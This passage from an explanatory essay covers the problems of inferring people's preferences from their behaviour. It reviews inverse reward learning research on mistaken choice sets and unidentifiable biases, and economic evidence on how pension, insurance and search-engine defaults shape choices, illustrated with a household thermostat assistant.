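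More data from the old boiler would not resolve this, a limit that Cao and colleagues proved and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates. But the errors don't affect every prediction. Rawat and Rust cite results from 2021 and 2026 showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function consistent with the behaviour.

### Options the person never considered

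An observer can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with dull packaging and more peanuts, so it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

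The error comes from the denominator of the choice formula, which sums over the options the robot assumes the shopper had. If the shopper saw only one pack, they would have bought it whatever they liked, so the purchase contains no information about their taste in peanuts. If the robot includes the cheaper pack in the sum anyway, it calculates that the purchase was more likely if the shopper likes flashy packaging, and it updates towards rewards that favour such packaging.

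An untouched thermostat can mislead an assistant in the same way. In the earlier example, one evening of inaction lowered the assistant's probability that the resident wanted 21 degrees from 0.5 to 0.12. If the resident was out that evening, the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by how the robot's assumed choice set overlaps with the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set. They simulated each class in four grid worlds, where a route to a goal could cross lava. The simulated person always demonstrated the best available route. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

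| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret (24 cases each) |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options, and extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's options, and extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options, and extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's options, and extra ones | No | 2.059 |

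The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's performance. Most of the harm came from a few very bad cases in the last class, where regret reached 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's choice set contained that route, but every other route in the set was shorter and crossed less lava. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst one available, and the robot inferred that the person liked both lava and long routes.

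This complete reversal can't happen if the robot's assumed choice set includes everything the person could have done, because the set will contain something worse than their choice as long as they had at least two options. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the assumed choice set large.

Assuming a large set of options can also mislead the robot, as another of their simulations shows. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal. The best route the person considered was long and crossed lava. The robot treated the lava-free route as one the person had rejected, which led to a regret of 0.666.

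### Too many options or too few

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend underestimating what the person could have done. In their example, an inexperienced user uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, and even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have made any movement, including many that would have spilled less, it infers that the user wanted to spill the coffee.

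When a robot learns from a person who always picks the best option available to them, it keeps a candidate reward function only if the person's choice is the best one in the robot's assumed set. If that set is too large, it may contain an option that is better under the true reward but that the person could not choose. The robot then rules out the true reward and can become certain of a wrong one. If the set is too small, the robot never rules out the true reward, because the person's choice is still the best option in the set. At worst, the set contains only that choice, and the robot learns nothing because every reward function fits it equally well.

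The simulations by Freedman and colleagues fit this better than their advice suggests. A set that contained only some of the person's options had a mean regret of 0.04. When the person could not choose the best option, as with the coffee, a set that was too large had a mean regret of 0.228. The difference is small compared with the variation between cases (standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.64). But a small set is safe only if the person had all the options in it. If some were unavailable, the set may only partly overlap with the person's real options, which is the kind of error that caused the most harm.

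Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too large a set of options makes a robot overconfident, but in simulations by Freedman and colleagues it tended to make the robot underconfident. The proof assumes a person who never makes mistakes, so adding an option can only eliminate candidate preferences. If the robot allows for mistakes, an extra option can weaken the leading candidate and leave the robot less sure. Jonnavittula and Losey still found overconfidence in simulations with error-prone users, so whether the robot becomes overconfident or underconfident probably depends on the task.

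To build a small set of alternatives, a robot needs some idea of what the person could have done. Waiting for the person to demonstrate these options takes too long, because people who are trying to teach well rarely show their worst ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead generates alternatives from the demonstrations, by adding small errors or by working out what would have happened with fewer or steadier joystick commands. The person could probably have produced these alternatives with less effort.

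In one study, ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the researchers had made impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A method that assumed the students had few options estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students rated it higher. However, the experiment guaranteed that the students' options were limited. It did not test people who could have done better and chose not to, and assuming that such people had few options would discard useful evidence about their preferences.

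Following this advice, the assistant would ignore an untouched thermostat dial unless there was some sign that the resident was home and had noticed the temperature. It would miss some evenings when the resident was content with 19 degrees, but it would not infer that a resident who was out had rejected 21.

### Liking the default or ignoring the alternatives

Even an observer who has the right options needs to know how the person chooses among them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone.

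Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a resident leaves the heating at 19 degrees every evening. All of these explanations predict exactly that:

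| How the resident chooses | What the resident wants | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Compares all the settings and picks the best | 19 degrees most | Keep 19 |
| Never considers changing the setting | 21 degrees most | Switch to 21 |
| Compares all the settings and picks the worst | 19 degrees least | Choose anything but 19 |

Starting the device at 21 degrees would separate the first two explanations, since a resident who likes 19 would turn it down and one who ignores the dial would not. But it would not rule out a resident who likes whatever setting the device starts at. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing someone in more environments does not solve the general problem. Cao and colleagues show that different environments can reveal the reward, but their result depends on already knowing the planner, which they assume follows the exponential rule.

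An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. If the assistant can choose only 19 or 21 degrees and knows nothing about the resident's preferences, the safest policy is to toss a coin. Even then, its average loss is half what it would be if it always chose the wrong setting.

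Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the third explanation in the table, even though it seems absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program containing any valid explanation can produce the person's behaviour by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into an empty explanation, such as "this person wants nothing and just behaves this way" or "this person wants to do exactly what they do", so these are always about as simple as the simplest valid explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so "tries to get 19 and likes it" is about as simple as "tries to avoid what they like and dislikes 19".

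A realistic explanation, by contrast, has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it more complex than the empty explanations, but they present this part as a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation has a very short code.

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine would need similar ones. They call these "normative assumptions" because observation alone can't supply them.

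They also suggest looking inside the decision process. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. The action is the same in both cases, but the steps leading to it differ. Inspecting those steps helps only if the observer knows what they represent, which is much harder to work out for a human brain than for a labelled computer program.

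### Learning the decision process from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well human biases could be learned from weak assumptions. They give the example of a student who estimates that a paper will take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who gets the bias wrong might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, when the student had underestimated the work.

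Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone can't identify the rewards, because a person who seeks rewards and one who avoids them can behave identically if their rewards are opposite. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the demonstrator's true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It learned how the demonstrator plans from those and then inferred the rewards in the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

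The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents moving around small grids. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of the agents also made random errors. Shah and colleagues measured what share of the maximum reward an agent could obtain by planning with the inferred rewards.

| How the system modelled the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
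|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to follow the exponential rule | 79.7% |
| Learned, with rewards known in most tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong bias, but only with a further assumption about the rewards or the planner. Without that assumption, the system recovered almost nothing.

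When the demonstrator was optimal, that failed version correctly predicted 72% of moves in new grids, more than any other version. A system with an exact mathematical planner predicted only 26%, yet recovered 98% of the maximum reward. Prediction scores are hard to interpret here because a square often has several equally good moves. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can predict someone's behaviour accurately even when its account of their preferences is nearly useless.

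The neural network also made the inference less accurate. For the optimal demonstrator, the version with known rewards recovered 87% of the maximum reward, compared with 98% for the exact planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The exact planner recovered at least 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators that made no random errors, even though it did not model their biases. But it recovered only 9% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made random errors.

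None of the simulated agents had a tendency to stick with a default, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect one, but the version with known rewards suggests a way to try. If a resident has said that they want 21 degrees and still leaves the heating at 20, the assistant can learn something about their inertia and allow for it on evenings when they have said nothing. Economists use the same approach where they can be confident about the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred from their serves what they believed about their chances.

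Another approach is to assume only a limit on how far a person's behaviour is from optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators at once. For each demonstrator, it finds all the reward functions under which their behaviour falls within a stated limit, then keeps those that fit all the demonstrators. The method doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes or a perfect demonstrator.

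Suppose two people who share a home both like 21 degrees. One tolerates temperatures within 1.5 degrees of their ideal and leaves the heating at 20. The other tolerates only half a degree and turns it to 21. An observer who knows these limits can place the first person's ideal between 18.5 and 21.5 degrees and the second's between 20.5 and 21.5, so a shared ideal must lie between 20.5 and 21.5. But if the observer thinks the first person also tolerates only half a degree, that person's range becomes 19.5 to 20.5, and the observer infers a seemingly more precise shared ideal of exactly 20.5, which rules out the true ideal of 21.

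## How strongly defaults change what people do

To correct for a default, an observer has to know how much of people's behaviour it causes. Economists have measured this mostly in workplace pensions, because employers change the default on a known date and keep records of what each employee does. In an opt-in plan, new employees save nothing until they ask to join. In an opt-out plan, the employer enrols them automatically and deducts a set share of their pay, the default contribution rate, unless they ask for something else. Both plans offer the same options, so if similar employees end up with different choices, the default is the likely cause.

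### One employer, before and after April 1998

The best-known measurement comes from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of a large American health care and insurance company. In April 1998 the company switched new employees from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in its savings plan, with a default contribution rate of 3% of salary. The financial terms stayed the same, including the 50 cents the company added to each dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary. Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before the switch with those hired after it.

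Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, reanalysed a modified sample of the same data and found that participation was 49.1% under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. This comparison shows the default's effect only if the two groups had the same preferences on average. The groups had similar observable characteristics, and participation was higher under opt-out in every subgroup that Goldin and Reck could define by pay, age, sex and race.

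An observer who treated enrolment as a preference would conclude that half of the employees hired before the switch wanted a pension, and six in seven of those hired after it. If automatic enrolment never drove away anyone who would otherwise have joined, then 37 of the 86 in every hundred who enrolled under it (43%) would have stayed out under the old rule. On the same assumption, 72% of the employees who stayed out under opt-in would have been enrolled if the company had hired them later.

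### How much the effect varies

Other employers have made the same switch with very different results. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines nine American firms that introduced automatic savings policies between 2005 and 2011. At three of the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, participation rose by about 72, 30 and 64 percentage points in the first months of employment.

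Comparing people hired in different years can mislead if the firm began attracting a different kind of employee. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as offering to add 50% to whatever the employee saved.

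The smallest rise in the table below is from Germany, where the government began automatically enrolling low-income employees in the public pension. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, found that participation rose by 23 percentage points even though most people actively opted out. A high opt-out rate therefore doesn't show that a default had little effect. The researchers also found that defaults matter less when the choice is simple, the incentive to enrol is low and opting out is easy.

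| Setting | Default contribution rate | Rise in participation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| US health care and insurance company | 3% of salary | 37 |
| US firm A | 2% of salary | 72 |
| US firm B | 4% of salary | 30 |
| US firm C | 4% of salary | 64 |
| Employees in Afghanistan | – | 40 |
| Low-income employees in Germany | – | 23 |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because researchers measured them at different times after enrolment. But firms B and C had the same default rate, and Choi and colleagues measured both within the first few months, so neither the default rate nor the timing can explain much of the gap between them.

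### How many people keep the default rate

Employees choose how much to save as well as whether to enrol. At firm A, the share of employees saving at exactly the default rate of 2% rose by 68 percentage points, almost as much as participation did, so nearly all the additional savers were saving at the rate the company had picked. Their contribution rate is therefore very little evidence of how much they wanted to save.

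People are less likely to keep a default that suits them badly. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a plan whose default was far higher than usual. The employer added money only to contributions above 12%, so 12% was probably the wrong rate for most people. Even so, 25% of employees had not opted out a year after joining the company, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults.

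Some employers also raise each employee's contribution rate by one percentage point a year unless the employee objects. An influential 2013 study by Shlomo Benartzi, Ehud Peleg and Richard Thaler reported that about 85% of employees accepted these default increases. Choi and colleagues found that only 43% accepted the increase on the first date it was due, averaged over 21 plans, and 29% on the third.

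Much of this disagreement may come from what each team counted. For all but one of their plans, Benartzi and colleagues could see only whether employees had opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether the contribution rate went up on the scheduled date. Under the first method, someone who cancels at the last minute counts as having accepted. A household assistant would make the same mistake if it announced a warmer thermostat setting for next week and took a few days of silence as consent. The difference in method can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because records from Vanguard, a large pension administrator, show acceptance of about 63%. Choi and colleagues suggest that the date of the increase may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample.

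The default had an effect even where most people refused the increases. At two of the firms, 30% and 27% of employees accepted the first increase. Among colleagues hired before the policy began, only 3% and 2% raised their rate by one point on the equivalent date.

At another firm, 43% of employees saving below 6%, the ceiling where the automatic increases stopped, accepted the increases. The overall acceptance rate was just 17% because it included many employees who already saved at or above the ceiling. The increase wasn't an option for them, so reading the 17% as widespread rejection would be an error in the choice set like those in the previous section.

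### Defaults also change the departures

The resident in the thermostat example changed the setting when it started at 19 degrees but left it alone when it started at 20. Pension records also show that moving a default further from what people want can lead some of them to depart from it when they would otherwise have kept it.

Taha Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* examines 101 American retirement plans that already enrolled people automatically and then raised the default contribution rate. When the default rose by three percentage points, for example from 3% to 6% of salary, average contributions rose by about 1.5% of salary. But participation fell by 1.7 points, and the share of employees who contributed something, but less than the old default, rose by 3.4 points.

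Some employees who would have kept a 3% default apparently chose 1%, 2% or nothing when the default was 6%. Under the 3% default, an observer would conclude that these employees were satisfied with saving 3%. If one of them wanted to save 1%, the observer would find out only under the 6% default, which the employee disliked enough to change.

A default can change many individual choices but have a small average effect, because increases and decreases offset each other. One firm in the study by Choi and colleagues had a default contribution rate of 5%, the highest among those that introduced automatic enrolment alone. Soon after enrolment, total contributions, including the employer's, were higher by 2.3% of income among automatically enrolled employees than among earlier hires. By the end of the first year the gap was only 0.6%, although more of the automatically enrolled employees were still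 saving. Choi and colleagues infer that the default lowered the contributions of some people who would otherwise have saved more than 5%.

### What happens after a few years

The size of a default effect depends on when it is measured. A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tracks employees hired under an opt-in rule. About 25% participated after one month, 55% after two months and 80% by month 20. Many of those who looked like non-savers in the first month had not joined yet.

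*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) followed the effect for longer, using data from over 100 American plans and a representative panel of British workers. Automatic enrolment produced the familiar gains in participation and contributions at 12 months, but these had shrunk by 36 months, and the average increase in savings was then modest.

An earlier version of the paper, Choukhmane (2019), shows how this happens by comparing employees hired in the year before and the year after 34 firms introduced automatic enrolment at 3% of salary. After one year, the median employee hired under opt-in had saved nothing in the plan, while the median automatically enrolled employee had saved about 3% of a year's salary. After three years, the medians were about the same, because opt-in employees who started late then saved at higher rates. The 75th percentiles also converged,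 but at the 25th percentile the automatically enrolled employees were still ahead.

According to Choukhmane, a 2004 study found that the median opt-in employee at Madrian and Shea's company had also caught up within two years, measured by pension balance relative to pay. So although the default changed participation by 37 percentage points, it had little lasting effect on how much the median employee saved.

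A long record is therefore usually better evidence of people's preferences than a short one, because people have had more chances to act. A longer record does not help with people who never act. They are probably most common among low savers, for whom the gap between the two groups persisted.

A default can also affect choices that people make after it no longer applies. Britain introduced automatic enrolment gradually, starting with the largest employers in 2012, so some people moved from a job that enrolled them automatically to one that did not. In an appendix, Choukhmane compares them with people who joined the same kind of opt-in employer from another job without automatic enrolment. People whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new plan (standard error 5.5). If the new employer also enrolled people automatically, the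 previous job made no measurable difference.

Choukhmane attributes the drop to people having less need to save in the new job because they had already saved more. Another possible explanation is that they expected the new employer to enrol them soon. The drop was 7.5 points among people whose new employer was not due to adopt automatic enrolment within a year, and larger among the rest, but these estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right. Either way, people stayed out of the second plan partly because of the default in the first, and an observer who saw only the second job could not know that.

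### Smaller effects on savings

Choi and colleagues make the strongest case that researchers have overestimated what automatic policies achieve. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced such policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant share of salary that would have produced the same pension balance by the time the employee left the firm, assuming a 5% annual return. They counted only money that stayed in the retirement system.

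Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies encouraged people to do, gives an average increase in savings of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gives 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone raised savings by 0.6% of income, adding automatic increases to existing automatic enrolment raised them by 0.2%, and introducing both together raised them by 0.8%.

Four things account for most of the reduction. Employees under opt-in rules raised their contributions on their own, and many people refused the automatic increases. Many employees also left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of pension balances in cash.

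Only the first two are about how people respond to the default contribution rate. The other two explain why a large effect on enrolment becomes a small effect on retirement wealth, which matters a great deal to a government but less to someone inferring preferences from enrolment. The paper is consistent with the large early jumps in participation and reports several of them.

For balances of the same size, employees subject to automatic policies cashed out about as often as those who were not, so cashing out did not seem to reveal which employees never wanted to save. Cashing out could also be the default for small balances. If a departing employee had less than $1,000 in the plan, the employer could close the account and post a cheque unless the employee asked to move the money to another retirement account. Almost all the money in accounts below $1,000 left the retirement system, compared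 with only about half in accounts just above $1,000, where the employer could not do this. People with $950 and $1,050 are unlikely to have very different views about retirement, so most of that drop is probably due to the rule.

People can also offset a pension default by saving less outside their pensions or borrowing more. Reuter notes in a review of the American evidence that people finance some of the additional saving with debt. Choi and colleagues report that Raj Chetty and colleagues, in a 2014 study of Denmark, estimated that people on average offset 30% of increases in compulsory pension saving in these ways. Compulsory contributions aren't defaults, because nobody can opt out of them, but people could have offset all of the increase if they cared only about their total saving.

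### Whether published studies exaggerate

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combined many studies of defaults. Choi and colleagues summarise its result as a large average effect. That average may be too high if researchers are more likely to publish striking results than weak ones.

Research on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave the options open, provides good evidence of this problem. Choi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who found that nudges had smaller effects when government teams ran them than in academic publications. DellaVigna and Linos attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to publication bias. However, they excluded nudges that change a default, so their correction doesn't directly apply to the figures above. A rise of 30 or 70 points in a firm's own records is also unlikely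 to arise by chance.

A subtler kind of selection may still affect the pension research. Choi and colleagues found some of the policies in their study by searching the records for large, lasting jumps in the number of people at one contribution rate. They acknowledge that this method could miss defaults that had little effect. They also discarded all but nine of the 86 policies they found, because the data were incomplete or the policy did not fit their design. The pension studies are good evidence that defaults can have very large effects, but weaker evidence about how large the typical effect is.

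### Who follows the default

People who keep a default differ systematically from those who opt out. In the plan with the 12% default, employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than predicted from the relationship between pay and contribution rates among other employees. In Germany, the default effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled, so their inaction is not evidence of what they prefer.

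A person can be passive under one default and active under another, so an observer who sees someone follow one default may be wrong to discount that person's inaction everywhere. *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* linked pension records to a survey and found that different characteristics predicted who followed the default under each rule. Financial literacy played an important role under opt-in, while present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits, was the strongest behavioural predictor under automatic enrolment. Jochem de Bresser and Marike Knoef reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Different defaults affect different groups differently*.

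If an observer applies the same average correction to everyone, it will be too small for the groups most affected by the default and too large for the rest. The most affected groups will still appear to prefer whatever the default is. If they are also poorer or less well informed, a system that learns from its users' inaction will make its largest errors about their preferences.

### Measuring the share due to the default

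The results vary so widely that it is risky to apply a figure from one setting to another. Suppose 80% of the employees in an opt-out plan are saving, and that the default never discourages anyone from joining. If the default raised participation by 30 points, as at firm B, then three in eight of the savers are there because of it. If it raised participation by 72 points, as at firm A, the share is nine in ten. Enrolment is modest evidence that a particular employee wants to save in the first case, and almost none in the second. Both firms were American employers offering the same kind of pension, and an observer could not tell from the 80% figure which case applied.

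A heating assistant has even less reason to rely on pension figures, since turning a dial is quicker than changing a contribution and people feel the result at once. The assistant could measure the default's effect by starting some evenings, chosen at random, at 19 degrees and others at 21, then comparing the final temperatures. If the evenings that start at 21 end 1.5 degrees warmer on average, three quarters of the starting difference remains after the resident has had a chance to adjust the dial. That figure would apply to this resident and this dial, and the assistant would need to measure it again if the resident got a remote control.

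## Why people keep a default, and what each reason implies

An observer can't interpret one person's inaction from the size of a default effect alone, because people keep defaults for different reasons. Two households might both leave the heating at 19 degrees on 80% of evenings, one because the dial is in a freezing hallway and the other because nobody thinks about the heating. An untouched dial means that nobody in the first household was very uncomfortable, but it is almost no evidence of how comfortable the second household was.

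Researchers have proposed five main reasons why people keep a default. Switching may take too much effort, people may not be paying attention, they may keep putting the change off, they may take the default as advice, or they may judge gains and losses relative to it. Each reason implies a different choice rule, and an observer needs the right rule to work out how likely someone with each possible preference was to keep the default.

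### The cost of leaving

Let Δ (delta) stand for how much more the person values the best alternative than the default, and c for the opt-out cost. The person leaves the default if Δ is greater than c.

If switching is worthwhile only when the gain is more than c, keeping the default shows only that the gain was at most c. The people who keep it include those who like it best and those who would prefer something else, but not by more than c. Leaving shows that the gain was more than c, so it puts a minimum on the strength of the preference, which a choice between the same two options would not do if nothing discouraged switching.

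Even a small cost of switching can keep many people with a default if they are nearly indifferent between the options. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches. When the researchers asked Google users which search engine they wanted as their default, only 1.2% moved to Bing. But an offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share among Google users to 31%. For most of those people, the preference for Google was worth less than a dollar a fortnight, so if they had started with Bing, an opt-out cost of a dollar would have kept them there. Other users had much stronger preferences, since an offer of $25 raised Bing's share only to 74%.

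The best-known attempt to put a price on inertia is *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013), which studied a large firm that made a major change to the insurance it offered. Handel compared two groups of about 1,500 employees each, with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year when the premiums for comprehensive insurance rose. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members already had comprehensive insurance, which continued as their default. The newer employees were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance at the higher price. Handel then fitted a model that also allowed for health risk and dislike of risk. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel reports that inertia cost the employees an average of $2,032 a year.

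If the opt-out cost were the only reason for this, filling in an insurance form to change plans would have to be about as unpleasant as losing $2,000, which is hard to believe. Handel's comparison is good evidence that the older group's choices reflected inertia as well as preference, but it does not show what caused the inertia. The two groups would have differed in the same way if the older employees had not noticed the new premiums.

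The Afghan savings experiment from the previous section removed most of the practical difficulty of leaving the default. Blumenstock and colleagues ran it with 949 employees of Roshan, the country's largest mobile phone operator. Employees could change their contribution rate by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message, and most of them understood how the account worked. The default still had a large effect. Among employees who started at 0% and were offered an extra 50% on anything they saved, 39% were still saving nothing after two months.

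### Inattention

A passive chooser keeps the default without comparing it with anything else. In the model Goldin and Reck use as their running example, active choosers consider both options and take the one they like better, while passive choosers consider only the default.

Suppose a share α of people choose actively and the rest passively keep the default. Someone who prefers the default keeps it either way, with probability 1. Someone who prefers the alternative keeps the default only if they are passive, which has probability 1 − α. Learning that someone kept the default therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer it by 1/(1 − α).

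| Share choosing actively (α) | Effect of one kept default on the odds | Probability that the person prefers the default, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | multiplied by 1.18 | 54% |
| 0.66 | multiplied by 2.9 | 75% |
| 0.9 | multiplied by 10 | 91% |

Leaving the default is much more informative than staying with it. In this model a passive chooser can't leave, so a single departure proves that the person prefers the alternative. It doesn't show how strongly, because an active chooser switches for any gain, however small.

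In the formula, α is the share of active choosers among people who prefer the alternative. If a cold room makes people notice the thermostat, residents who want more warmth will be more attentive than the average resident, so keeping the default setting will be stronger evidence of preferring it than the share of active choosers among all residents suggests. The evidence will be weaker than that share suggests if the people who would gain most from switching are also the busiest.

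The inference also depends on whether the same people are inattentive every time. Suppose α is 0.15 and the resident leaves the heating at 19 degrees for ten evenings. If attention comes and goes independently each evening, the ten evenings together multiply the odds that the resident prefers 19 by about 5, which raises the probability from 50% to 84%. But if 85% of residents never think about the dial and the rest always do, the first evening raises the probability to 54% and the other nine don't change it.

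Allcott and colleagues found persistent inattention. They paid one group of participants $10 to change their default search engine for two days, and gave them no instructions or payments after that. Among the Google users who accepted, 66% were still using Bing after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In the exit survey, 38% of those still on Bing said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

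Another group had to use Bing for the full two weeks to earn its payment, and then had to choose an engine. Only 33% of the Google users in this group who had switched for $10 stayed with Bing. Among those who had switched under the two-day offer and were not asked to choose, 60% were still using Bing after two weeks. The 27-point difference roughly measures the share of people who kept Bing only because nobody asked them to choose. It is probably too low, because the two-day offer attracted more people (81% against 58%), and those who would accept Bing for two days but not for two weeks presumably like it less.

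Allcott and colleagues fitted their full model to the data and estimated that switching costs were negligible and that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. This corresponds to the middle row of the table. The study covered only online survey takers on desktop computers, so the share may differ for other people and devices.

### Procrastination

Some people notice the default, dislike it, could change it easily, and still keep it for months because they always mean to change it tomorrow. One explanation is present bias. Blumenstock and colleagues use a model based on work by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which switching has a cost c on the day and a benefit v that comes later. The person multiplies everything in the future by β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias (and has no connection with the β in reward-rational choice). From today's point of view the options are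 worth:

Switch today: βv − c

Switch tomorrow: β(v′ − c)

Here v′ is the benefit that remains after a day's delay. Waiting until tomorrow looks better whenever the benefit lost by waiting, v − v′, is smaller than c(1 − β)/β.

Suppose the wrong savings rate costs an employee $3 a day, working out the right one would take an unpleasant hour that the employee would pay $20 to avoid, and β is 0.8. The threshold is then $5 a day, which is more than the $3 loss, so the employee puts the task off. An employee who is naive about this expects to do it tomorrow, but makes the same comparison the next day and puts it off again. After 180 days the employee has lost $540.

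Keeping the default shows only that one more day at the wrong rate made little difference to this employee, and it puts no limit on the total gain from switching. An observer who knew about the $20 and applied the opt-out cost rule would wrongly conclude that a better rate was worth at most $20 to the employee. Leaving the default shows that the person thought the change was worth the trouble, but the timing can mislead. Someone who switches on the last day before a deadline may have wanted to for months and put it off until they no longer could.

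Almost all switching had stopped two months after the accounts opened. Blumenstock and colleagues then tested this explanation by giving randomly chosen employees different kinds of prompts to switch.

| Prompt | Employees | Changed their savings rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phone survey about money and the account | 441 | 0.7% |
| Text message giving the current rate and a number to call | 224 | 2.7% |
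| Offer of a financial consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

If employees had forgotten about the account, the text message should have worked better. In the consultation, someone from human resources offered to answer questions, estimate what the employee would receive at different savings rates and change the rate on the spot. Of the 54 employees who changed their rate, 47 had asked for help with the calculations. This suggests the main obstacle was the effort of thinking the decision through, although employees who asked for help may already have been more inclined to change their rate.

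The effort of working out the best choice could explain why someone never switches, but not why they keep planning to. To see whether present bias could explain this, Blumenstock and colleagues measured it in each employee by offering real payments on different dates. Employees at the 90th percentile of β, where a higher β means less present bias, were 9 percentage points less likely to be at their default after two months than those at the 10th percentile. Employees' general patience about the future did not predict who stayed. These results fit procrastination better than a considered decision that the benefits were too far away.

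β is linked to keeping the default, but only weakly. On its own, it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who kept the default. Most people made no change even after the consultation. Procrastination probably explains part of the default effect at Roshan, but the experiment does not show how much.

The study does show that inaction can reveal little about what people want. Of the 161 employees who started at 0% and were offered no extra money, only one began saving in the first two pay periods. After six months, Roshan ended the extra payments for everyone and asked all employees to decide whether to continue with the account. 34% of this group then chose to save. Some of them may have warmed to the idea over the six months, but an observer who had taken their inaction as a refusal would have been wrong about a third of them. One employee who started at 5% said he had meant to change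 his rate in each of the six months, but had never found time to think about how it would affect his monthly budget.

### Reading the default as advice

A default also gives people information if they think someone chose it for a reason. They keep it if it looks best given everything they know, including that it is the default. This reason for keeping a default doesn't depend on effort or inattention, so it might apply even to a careful person with plenty of time.

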